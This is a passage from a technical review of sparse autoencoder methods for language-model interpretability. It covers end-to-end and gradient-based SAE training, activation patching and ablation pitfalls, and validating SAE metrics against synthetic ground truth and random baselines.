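where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the predictions with and without the SAE, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the penalty on the coefficients $c_i$. They call the result an end-to-end SAE. A second version adds the squared error at later layers:

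$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{k} \|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\|^2.$$

The sum runs over the $n$ layers after the SAE, $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ when the model runs on the reconstruction, and "ds" is short for downstream. Neither version includes the error at the SAE's own layer.

The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raise the loss by similar amounts, from a baseline of 3.14. The last column gives the average length of the reconstruction as a share of the original's length, leaving out the first token.

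| Trained on | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss (nats) | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 92% |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 31% |
| KL divergence and later squared error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 56% |

For the same increase in loss, the ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the one trained on KL divergence alone. With equal numbers of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs twice the data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably close the gap.

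The end-to-end SAEs had much worse local reconstruction, so they would look like failures if judged by reconstruction error. A vector with 31% of the original's length has a squared error of at least $(1 - 0.31)^2$, or 48% of the original's squared length, even if it points in the right direction. Normalisation removes most of this shortening's effect on later layers, but Braun and colleagues found that the end-to-end SAEs also reproduced directions less accurately than the ordinary one.

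Some of what SAEs trained on the model's output leave out seems to be unimportant. Before layer 10, the first principal component (PC1) of GPT-2's activations nearly coincides with the direction of the first token's massive activations. For the SAE trained with squared error at later layers, the correlation between the original and reconstructed PC1 components was 0.996 at the first token but 0.26 at other tokens. Braun and colleagues replaced the PC1 component at those other tokens with values from different texts. This changed the predictions by 0.01 nats, less than the same test on any other of the top 30 components. The ordinary SAE reproduced this variation and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from PC1, while the end-to-end SAE had two features in the same region. PC1 bypass also removes the need for features to reconstruct PC1, but it does so by copying the component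 exactly.

### The same predictions by another route

An SAE trained only on KL divergence can output any activation that leads to the right prediction. Braun and colleagues worried that it might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else, or doesn't use at all. They found that its reconstructions led to activations much further from the original ones at every later layer than an ordinary SAE's did, even though both SAEs raised the loss by the same amount.

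This is why they added the squared error at later layers. It brought the errors in the last layers close to those of the ordinary SAE, but it also required about nine more active features per token in the example above. These features were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones in an automated test in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict the feature's activity.

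The added term brings back some of the original problem, because squared error at a later layer also gives more weight to high-variance directions. The length of the first token's activation suggests that this matters. At layer 6, the SAE trained on KL divergence alone kept only 11% of that length, while the one trained with the added term kept 99%. The massive activations persist in the later layers, so an SAE that shrinks them would have a very large squared error there. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage the SAE to learn features that are less important to the predictions.

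### Are the features more influential?

Training SAEs on a model's predictions does not necessarily give their features more influence over those predictions. Lee and Heimersheim added features that were not active in a text to GPT-2's activations and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. Features from SAEs trained on KL divergence alone had the least effect. When the activations were moved a short distance, features from ordinary SAEs also had more effect than those from SAEs trained with the squared error at later layers, but the difference shrank as the distance grew.

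They suggest that end-to-end features have less effect because they are spread more evenly over all directions, and errors of that kind affect GPT-2 less than covariance-matched ones. They also point out that the comparison may be unfair, because they matched the SAEs by number of active features, at around 30, and an end-to-end SAE preserves far more of the model's performance with 30 features than an ordinary one does. For every type of SAE, features had more effect when fewer of them were active. If the SAEs were matched by loss instead, the ordinary SAE would have more than twice as many active features as the end-to-end one, so the gap would probably narrow and might reverse.

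The SAEs also aren't trained for what this test measures. Training rewards a feature for restoring the right prediction in texts where it is active, not for having a large effect when someone adds it elsewhere.

### A short fine-tune

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the improvement in loss doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a mixture for the last 25 million tokens:

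$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big).$$

The factor $\alpha$ is reset for each batch to keep the two terms equally large. This method reduced the rise in loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat training on both terms throughout, except for SAEs with only 20 active features. Dropping the squared error term and using KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss but a much worse squared error.

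Much of the excess damage from ordinary SAEs seems to have a simple cause, since a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights, which can change each weight matrix's output along only two directions, gave more than half of the improvement. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes small changes to the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen found that this also lowers the loss, but combining such methods adds little, which suggests they correct the same errors. Changing the model is less attractive for interpretability because the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one under study.

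A lower loss didn't consistently make the features more useful. On SAEBench, fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others, and the pattern depended on the type of SAE. SAEs trained on both terms from the start did noticeably worse on several tests than ordinary SAEs with a similar loss. One of these tests checks whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as its language. Karvonen suspected that the order of the training data was the cause, because end-to-end training has to process whole texts and can't shuffle activations from different ones. But increasing the batch size from 2 texts to 32, which should reduce that problem, made no significant difference to fine-tuned SAEs. Karvonen also suggested that end-to-end features may be truer to the model but harder to interpret with current tests.

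### Gradients, readouts and Jacobians

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, used information about the output without adding it to the training loss. They found that the length of a random error in GPT-2's activations poorly predicts its effect on GPT-2's loss, and that the effects of errors of the same length can differ by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The gradient of GPT-2's loss predicted the effect better, especially for small errors and in later layers.

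Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that selects features differently. An ordinary one keeps the features with the largest coefficients $z_i$. Theirs keeps those with the largest values of

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, |f_i \cdot \nabla L|,$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's direction and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss at the activation. The second term is proportional to a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if one switched the feature off. The SAE still learns from squared error, but it can only use, and therefore only improve, features that pass this selection.

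On layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and raised the loss slightly less. The difference was clearer in steering, where adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens it promotes by more than five times as much, on average, as adding a TopK feature's direction. The most influential features of the two kinds were similar, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing.

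However, the improvement in loss is hard to interpret. The gradient at a token depends on which token came next, so the selection uses information that the model doesn't have when it predicts. This might by itself help the SAE choose features that keep the loss low. The steering results don't have this problem, because adding a direction involves no selection.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead uses slopes to try to limit how many of an MLP's output features each input feature affects. It trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and penalises the slopes of the output features with respect to the input features. With $k$ active features on each side, at most $k^2$ of these slopes can be nonzero, which makes the penalty practical to compute. The method could make the MLP's computation easier to follow, but each SAE is still trained for low reconstruction error,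 and the penalty doesn't distinguish errors that would change the model's predictions from those that wouldn't.

Another approach is to preserve what a linear probe can decode. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, fits probes separately to the activations and to their reconstructions and penalises differences between their predictions, in addition to squared error. If all possible targets for the probes count equally and the reconstruction may use only a fixed number of dimensions, the cost of dropping a principal component with total squared size $\sigma^2$ is

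$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda'}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda'$ depends on how strongly one penalises large probe weights. For components of size 99 and 1, with $\lambda' = 1$, the costs are 0.98 and 0.25. Squared error would make the first 99 times as important, and here it is only about four times as important. The order stays the same, so a direction with less variance never counts for more unless one specifies which targets matter. And preserving what probes can decode is still different from preserving what the model uses.

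Better optimisation can also help without any change to the objective. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) rescales the updates to an SAE's features according to how the coefficients vary, so that rarely active features take larger steps. In a test with planted features, whose directions were known, this raised the average cosine similarity between learned and planted directions from 0.17 to 0.48 and the variance explained from 53.5% to 62.2%. Some of the failings of ordinary SAEs may therefore come from the optimisation method rather than from squared error itself.

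### Replacing several layers at once

To trace a computation through a model, one has to replace several layers with reconstructions in the same run. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, point out that much of the residual stream at one layer is a simple function of the stream at an earlier one, so separate SAEs waste features on the same information. They fit a linear map with an offset, $x' \approx Ax + c$, from one selected layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on the remainder $r = x' - Ax - c$. The reconstruction of the later layer is then

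$$\hat{x}' = A\hat{x} + c + \hat{r},$$

with $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction of the earlier layer and $\hat{r}$ the output of the later SAE.

At four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these "ReSAEs" explained 78.0 to 86.4% of the variance, depending on sparsity, compared with 82.3 to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. When every SAE received activations from an unmodified run, ReSAEs still gave a lower loss at every sparsity level. When each SAE received activations already altered by the SAEs at earlier layers, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features and ReSAEs did better with 160 or more. In Gemma-2-9B, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats in this harder setting, and ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37.

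Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs give up variance in order to keep what the model uses, but the ReSAEs' advantage could also come from having more features available. The test overwrites the residual stream at every position, so the predictions depend only on the reconstruction at the last replaced layer. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from its own active features, up to 320 per token in the largest setting, while a ReSAE uses the features of all four layers, which could total 1,280. Replacing all four layers with ordinary SAE reconstructions raised the loss by much less than the sum of the increases from replacing each layer separately, which is consistent with the last replacement overwriting the others.

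The variance figures also seem to summarise all four layers, although only the last one affects the loss. ReSAEs might explain less variance overall but not at the last layer. Comparing variance and loss at that layer alone, with the same number of features used for each reconstruction, would show whether the two measures disagree.

Like the fine-tuned SAEs, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs on some tests of their features and worse on others. With 40 active features, probes using the best five ReSAE features were 87.9% accurate, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. But ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing a misleading attribute from a classifier without damaging the rest.

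### What an average over ordinary text can hide

Output-based scores are nearly always averages over large amounts of text, so a rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to them. Suppose a behaviour matters at one token in 100,000, and the reconstruction ruins it, raising the loss by 5 nats each time. The average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. The SAEs in Braun and colleagues' comparison raised it by more than 2,000 times as much, so nobody would notice the extra increase.

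Deshpande's SAEs for GPT-2 Small show that average KL divergence can improve while performance on a specific task gets worse. On ordinary text, their KL divergence was 1 to 3% lower than that of ordinary SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. But their accuracy at predicting whether John gave something to Mary or to himself was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower, in all three pairs of training runs. These differences are small, but someone who chose between the SAEs by average KL divergence would have picked the worse one for studying this task. Testing on particular behaviours solves this problem only for behaviours researchers already know to look for.

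Even an SAE that preserved every prediction might not have found the features that the model uses. Braun and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, and so should optimise for this directly. That seems reasonable, other things being equal. But Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active feature per token, so the predictions wouldn't change, but it would explain nothing about how the model works.

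Limiting the number of features rules out this extreme case but still leaves many possible solutions. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on KL divergence alone from two random starting points, they got quite different sets of features that gave similar predictions. When two sets reproduce the predictions equally well, we can't tell from the predictions which set, if either, the model uses. Ordinary SAEs and those trained with squared error at later layers were more consistent, but consistency doesn't prove that the model uses the features, since features partly aligned with PC1 also recurred once Delisle and Tan added a coefficient penalty.

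## When do intervention tests mislead?

Matching predictions can't show which features a model uses, so researchers also edit a feature's value and measure how the output changes. An expected change doesn't show that the model normally uses that feature, though researchers often conclude that it does, because the edit can affect the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. The edit can also miss a pathway that the model relies on.

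### How a patch can create its own effect

Activation patching runs a model on one input while replacing part of its activations with values from another. Patching from input A into input B along a unit direction $v$ gives

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

The component along $v$ now has A's value, and everything perpendicular to $v$ still comes from B.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output even if the model doesn't use $v$. A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 on both inputs, but later layers would respond to any other value. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because no later layer reads the first and the second has the same value on both inputs.

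We can also patch along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two axes. The component along $v$ is 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so the patch adds $(1,1)$ to B's activation and turns $(-1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. The later layers respond to the second coordinate's change from 0 to 1. Replacing B's whole activation with A's would have left that coordinate at 0 and had no effect.

On each of the two inputs, the components along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ are equal to each other, but after the patch they have opposite signs. Checking the patched vector's length wouldn't reveal this unnatural combination, because the vector is as long as the two original ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*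 (2025) tries to avoid unnatural combinations by looking for subspaces that share little information, instead of ones that maximise the effect of a patch.

### The experiment on names

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the person John gave something to. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the two names to the residual stream, and name mover heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier research had found it contributes little to the task.

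One experiment used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. On test sentences with new names, objects and places, patching the MLP's neuron activations along the trained direction reduced the logit difference between the right name and the other name by 46.7%. Patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output reduced it by 13.5%, and patching only the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero did not reduce it. Replacing all of the MLP's activations increased it by 8%.

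DAS found a direction with an even larger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about the order of names. Such directions also exist for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, and each one corresponds to a small weight edit with nearly the same effect. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

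They propose checking a patch by repeating it without the part of the direction that later weights ignore, by replacing the component's whole activation, or by finding out which earlier components write to the direction. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. The residual stream has no direction that all later heads ignore, so for the first check they used the directions that the name movers read. Replacing the whole activation there reversed the preference, much as patching the trained direction did.

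### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information. Their first argument concerns a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the signal. But Wu and colleagues calculate that if one keeps only the part of the third coordinate's direction that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, a patch has only 20% of its original effect, so the proposed check would reject a correct direction.

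This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.8 with the shortened vector, but 5, the full effect, if the vector is first rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, and they expect this to make the problem worse, but it removes the problem. The check still isn't much use in this network, because the misleading direction passes it too. The network has a single output, so there is only one direction to read, and patching along it always copies the output.

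Their more general point is sounder. Activations need not vary only along directions that later weights read, so a direction that faithfully represents a concept can have a part that those weights don't read. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps the roles of the correct and misleading directions. Calling a direction illusory in a real model therefore assumes that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units.

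The reply also disputes the evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They warn that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of the preference. But the change in GPT-2 is considerable. The model typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in logits, leaves about 6 to 1.

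Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may not work for any others. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version by Makelov and colleagues, which says the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting is a poor explanation for the result on names, though, since that direction worked on new sentences.

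Both sides agree that the order of the names is in the residual stream after layer 8, but they disagree about what the MLP direction means. The MLP might contain two signals about the order that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Removing one of the features that jointly rebuild PC1 breaks a cancellation in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues find this explanation of the MLP result unlikely, partly because the same reasoning would imply hidden signals in almost every MLP between two communicating heads. Replacing the whole MLP activation didn't weaken the preference, which supports their view of what the model normally uses. But a larger effect than whole-activation patching isn't proof of an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than replacing the whole stream, 141% compared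 with 124%.

### What should replace a removed value?

Ablation raises a related problem, because its result depends on the replacement value. For a component with mean $m$ and variance $\lambda$, the earlier small-edit comparison of zero and mean ablation extends to resampling:

| Replacement | Mean squared edit | With mean 10 and variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\lambda + m^2$ | 101 |
| Mean | $\lambda$ | 1 |
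| Value from an unrelated input (resampling) | $2\lambda$ | 2 |

Resampling a component makes an edit with twice the expected squared size of mean ablation, because the old and new values both vary. Both methods remove the correct information, but resampling also adds incorrect information. However, resampled values occur naturally, while a mean may not. For example, if a component is always 1 or −1, its mean of 0 never occurs, and later layers may respond to it unusually.

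*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) finds that zero ablation requires keeping more components to preserve performance. Under zero ablation, a component can look essential only because later components depend on its average output.

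*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constants that increase the model's loss least. Under the approximation in the table, the best constant is the mean, but it can differ from the mean when the response is nonlinear. The method leaves the first token's activation unchanged because it is the same for every input and so carries no information about the text. This should also avoid disrupting attention sinks.

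A more targeted option is to take the replacement value from a paired input that differs in only one respect, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. This leaves most of what the two inputs share unchanged. But the result applies only to that contrast, and a component that matters in the same way for both inputs can appear unimportant.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Testing thousands of features one at a time requires thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the gradient of an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

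$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla F(x).$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature. $F$ can't be the KL divergence from the original predictions, because the gradient of that divergence is zero before the edit, so every estimate would be zero.

Guo and colleagues tested these estimates on SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. For small steps along a feature's direction, the estimate and the actual effect were almost equal. For steps as large as the feature's highest observed activity, the estimate still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half for most features.

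In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first had almost no effect. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as long as the first. This example was chosen after the overall results were known, but it shows why the gradient helps.

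A feature can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate does nothing, and the gradient with respect to it is correctly zero. Guo and colleagues found another common cause of disagreement between probes and interventions in three of the models, where about a third of the selected features affected the answer but the probe predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token, the only position the probe used.

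The proof that observations alone can't determine the effect of some edits applies directly to these tests, because nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in directions along which the data never varied. This is partly because the samples were small. Each group of prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between their activations could span at most 10 dimensions.

Using gradients to estimate the effects of patches doesn't prevent the problem with DAS directions. If the output in the two-dimensional example is twice the second coordinate, the gradient is $(0,2)$. Attribution patching then estimates an effect of 0 for replacing the whole activation and 2 for patching along $v$, which are the same effects the actual patches have.

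### Compensation and collateral damage

An ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing one component caused later, normally inactive components to take over. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by just 0.5. This measures how much the model depends on the head, but understates what the head normally contributes. If the backup head's output were held fixed during the ablation, the logit would fall by the full 3.

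A large effect does not by itself show that a component has a particular function. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that predict closing brackets. Probes could decode distance from the models' activations, but removing the few dimensions the probes used hardly affected accuracy, while removing the same number of random dimensions caused substantial drops. Even at 32 of 64 dimensions, removing the probe's subspace reduced accuracy much less than removing a random one. Without the random comparison, any drop from removing that many of the probe's dimensions might look like evidence that the model uses distance.

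Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used more closely matched controls in Gemma-2-2B. They selected features that were active in at least 90% of examples of a task, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. They removed these features at the last token and compared the result with removing the same number of other features that were active about as often and as strongly. In one type of SAE, removing 20 selected features reduced accuracy on the made-up rules from 100% to 17.9%, while removing the controls reduced it to 92.1% on average. Removing the selected features did more damage than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In the weakest case, accuracy was 95.7% with the selected features removed and 98.3% with the controls removed.

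These controls show that the features matter more than similarly active ones, but not that they serve only the task in question, because removing features necessary for every task would give the same result. Several of the selected features did recur across tasks.

### The same feature in different contexts

Hoang and colleagues also tested whether removing a feature has the same effect each time. In up to 64 texts where the feature was active, they recorded how removing it changed all the logits, then compared the directions of these changes. They measured each change by comparing the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so nothing else differed.

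Only 25 of about 10,600 country-related features with enough data to classify had effects along a single consistent direction. Across the three types of SAE, between 14% and 36% of these features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions. Of 239 features selected on the copying, rule and translation tasks, 159 fitted none of the categories, 74 had diffuse effects and only three had a consistent direction.

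A model can use a feature even if the feature's effect varies between texts. A feature that helps copy a word should favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so averaging its effect on one fixed token could make it look useless. The classification also gives equal weight to every logit, including those of tokens too unlikely to affect the prediction, so some of the variation may not matter in practice. Hoang and colleagues tested only one layer of one model.

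### A toy audit with known features

Nobody knows a real model's correct features in advance, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model represented only 22 of them. Bal then trained a good SAE with four active features and a deliberately poor one with 13, and matched each known feature to the SAE feature closest in direction. A common standard counts a known feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.9.

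Bal then gave the model inputs containing only one known feature and checked whether the matching SAE feature became active. Removing a feature that never becomes active can't have any effect. In the poor SAE, 17 of 22 matches were inactive, which gives the paper's headline figure of 77%. But most of these matches were below the 0.9 standard, so the figure doesn't describe recovered features, although the abstract suggests it does. When Bal repeated the experiment with more controlled computation, three of 18 recovered features were inactive in the poor SAE and two of 22 in the good one.

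All five matches had the same cause. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, such as $u$ and $-u$, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. Since SAE coefficients can't be negative, that feature became active for only one member of the pair. Steering with a negative multiple of its direction still strongly increased the other member in the model's output. So the model used the direction, but the SAE's coefficient didn't reflect this. Requiring the cosine to be positive would have rejected all five matches.

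The rates come from one run per SAE and about 20 features, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in language models. Bal also tested a public GPT-2 SAE on 83 concepts. Only seven passed a weaker cosine standard of 0.5, and one of those was inactive.

### Making an intervention informative

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect behaviour, but others activate hidden pathways, so a test can end up measuring behaviour that never normally occurs. To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. Copying values from real inputs also helps, but the two-dimensional example shows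 that the whole combination of values has to be natural.

Controls should match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares each learned subspace with a random one perpendicular to it and rescales the random edit to the same length. It measures success by how much of the difference between a clean and a corrupted input the patch restores:

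$$\text{restoration} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $D$ is the difference between two answers' logits. If $D$ is 3 on the clean input, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the patch restores 75%. Pairs with almost equal clean and corrupted values can produce huge scores, so the experiment leaves them out.

Removing a component and restoring it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose two components each carry a signal of 1, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one doesn't change the output, but if both are removed, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two, removing either one reduces the output to 0, and restoring only one after removing both has no effect. An experimenter who ran only the removal test would call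 both components unimportant in the first network and essential in the second.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) runs both tests on a model before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 18.9% to 41.1%. The experiment swaps the two versions' activations within an eight-dimensional "think subspace". The table gives the share of the improvement that disappeared when the trained model received the original's values in this subspace, and the share that appeared when the original received the trained model's values.

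| Eight dimensions swapped | Improvement removed | Improvement restored |
|---|---|---|
| Think subspace | 75% | 50% |
| Top principal components | 22% | 25% |
| Random subspace | −3% | 10% |

The think subspace had the largest effect in both directions, larger even than a control chosen for its high variance. But the swaps also changed how much the models wrote. The trained model's answers averaged about 4,200 tokens after the think swap and 6,900 after the random one, so the subspace might mainly control how long the model reasons. A control that shortened the answers by the same amount in another way would help separate the two explanations.

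## How should an interpretability metric be validated?

A matched control helps to interpret a single intervention, but a metric that ranks hundreds of SAEs needs its own validation. Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check the ranking against them. They can instead test the metric on cases where they know the answer and cases where there is nothing to find, compare it with other metrics, repeat the measurement, and see whether the score changes when something important does.

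### Known answers

One way to validate a metric is to build artificial activations from chosen directions, so that the right answer is known, then train SAEs on them and count how many of the directions the SAEs find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them in random amounts. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so they matched the data in size and sparsity.

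In the more realistic version of the experiment, the most common directions were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE found 43% of the true directions while the others found only 7 to 9%. The other three were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of features so that even the smallest gives a rough reconstruction.

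An SAE can miss most of the directions and still explain most of the variance, because the common directions account for so much of it. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of directions produce about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. The SAEs found almost only the common directions, but they could partly reconstruct the others from combinations of wrong features. Weighting by variance therefore hides rare features as well as low-variance directions. It also hid the difference between the SAE designs, since the TopK SAE found about five times as many directions as the others but had the same variance score.

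Uneven frequencies can't be the whole explanation, though. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. The task was solvable, since the TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions.

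Other artificial data also show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but the best design differs between datasets. In one setting of *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which had about 12,000 true directions, the SAE with the best reconstruction explained 47% of the variance and scored 0.01 on a measure of recovery. An older ReLU SAE explained 44% and scored 0.55, while a TopK SAE explained 41% and scored 0.05. TopK did far worse than ReLU here but was the best design in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, so one artificial dataset is a poor guide to which design will work on a real model.

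In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features. The best match for a true feature typically had a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7, well below the 0.95 required for recovery. The SAEs also used about ten times as many active features as the data contained, which probably explains how they reconstructed the data so well with the wrong directions.

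### Random baselines

For real models, one way to test a metric is to score SAEs that are partly random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with some of their weights fixed at random starting values. In a milder version, each feature's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table gives the variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs and the RAVEL scores of BatchTopK SAEs. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others.

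| What stays random | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
| Feature directions, partly | 79% | up to 0.78 |
| Feature directions, entirely | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 60% | 0.63 |

They conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The close matches come mostly from the milder version, which is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction fixes 64% of a direction's squared length and leaves 36% to be set by training. Such a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting one, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically reaches about 0.02. The SAEs with entirely random directions or encoders left nearly three times as much variance unexplained as the ordinary SAE.

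In these comparisons, variance explained separated trained SAEs from random ones better than the tests of interpretability did. In one, accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature was 0.70 both with entirely random directions and with the trained SAE. In the automated interpretability test described earlier, the partly random SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

A stricter control randomizes everything except a threshold that sets how many features are active. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built one for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The half-random SAEs scored around 0.6, much closer to a trained SAE. Training either half of an SAE therefore seems to raise the score a lot, and a good score from a half-random SAE doesn't mean that a random one would do as well.

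The fully random SAE also provides a baseline for probe accuracy. Probes using its best five features were 74% accurate, compared with 86% for the trained SAE. An accuracy of 80% is therefore only about halfway between the two, although it seems much better when compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Clustering provides a similar baseline for variance explained. Heimersheim's experiment suggests that an SAE that explains 85% of the variance may be only a small improvement on a very crude description.

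Chanin also kept a trained SAE's encoder but shuffled its decoder directions, so that each feature wrote the wrong vector, which would ruin any reconstruction. Probing accuracy stayed at 86% and the automated interpretability score at 0.79, because neither test uses those directions. The RAVEL score fell to 0.29. Anyone who plans to steer a model with a feature's direction therefore needs a test like RAVEL, even if the feature does well on probing.

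### Dead salmon and random networks

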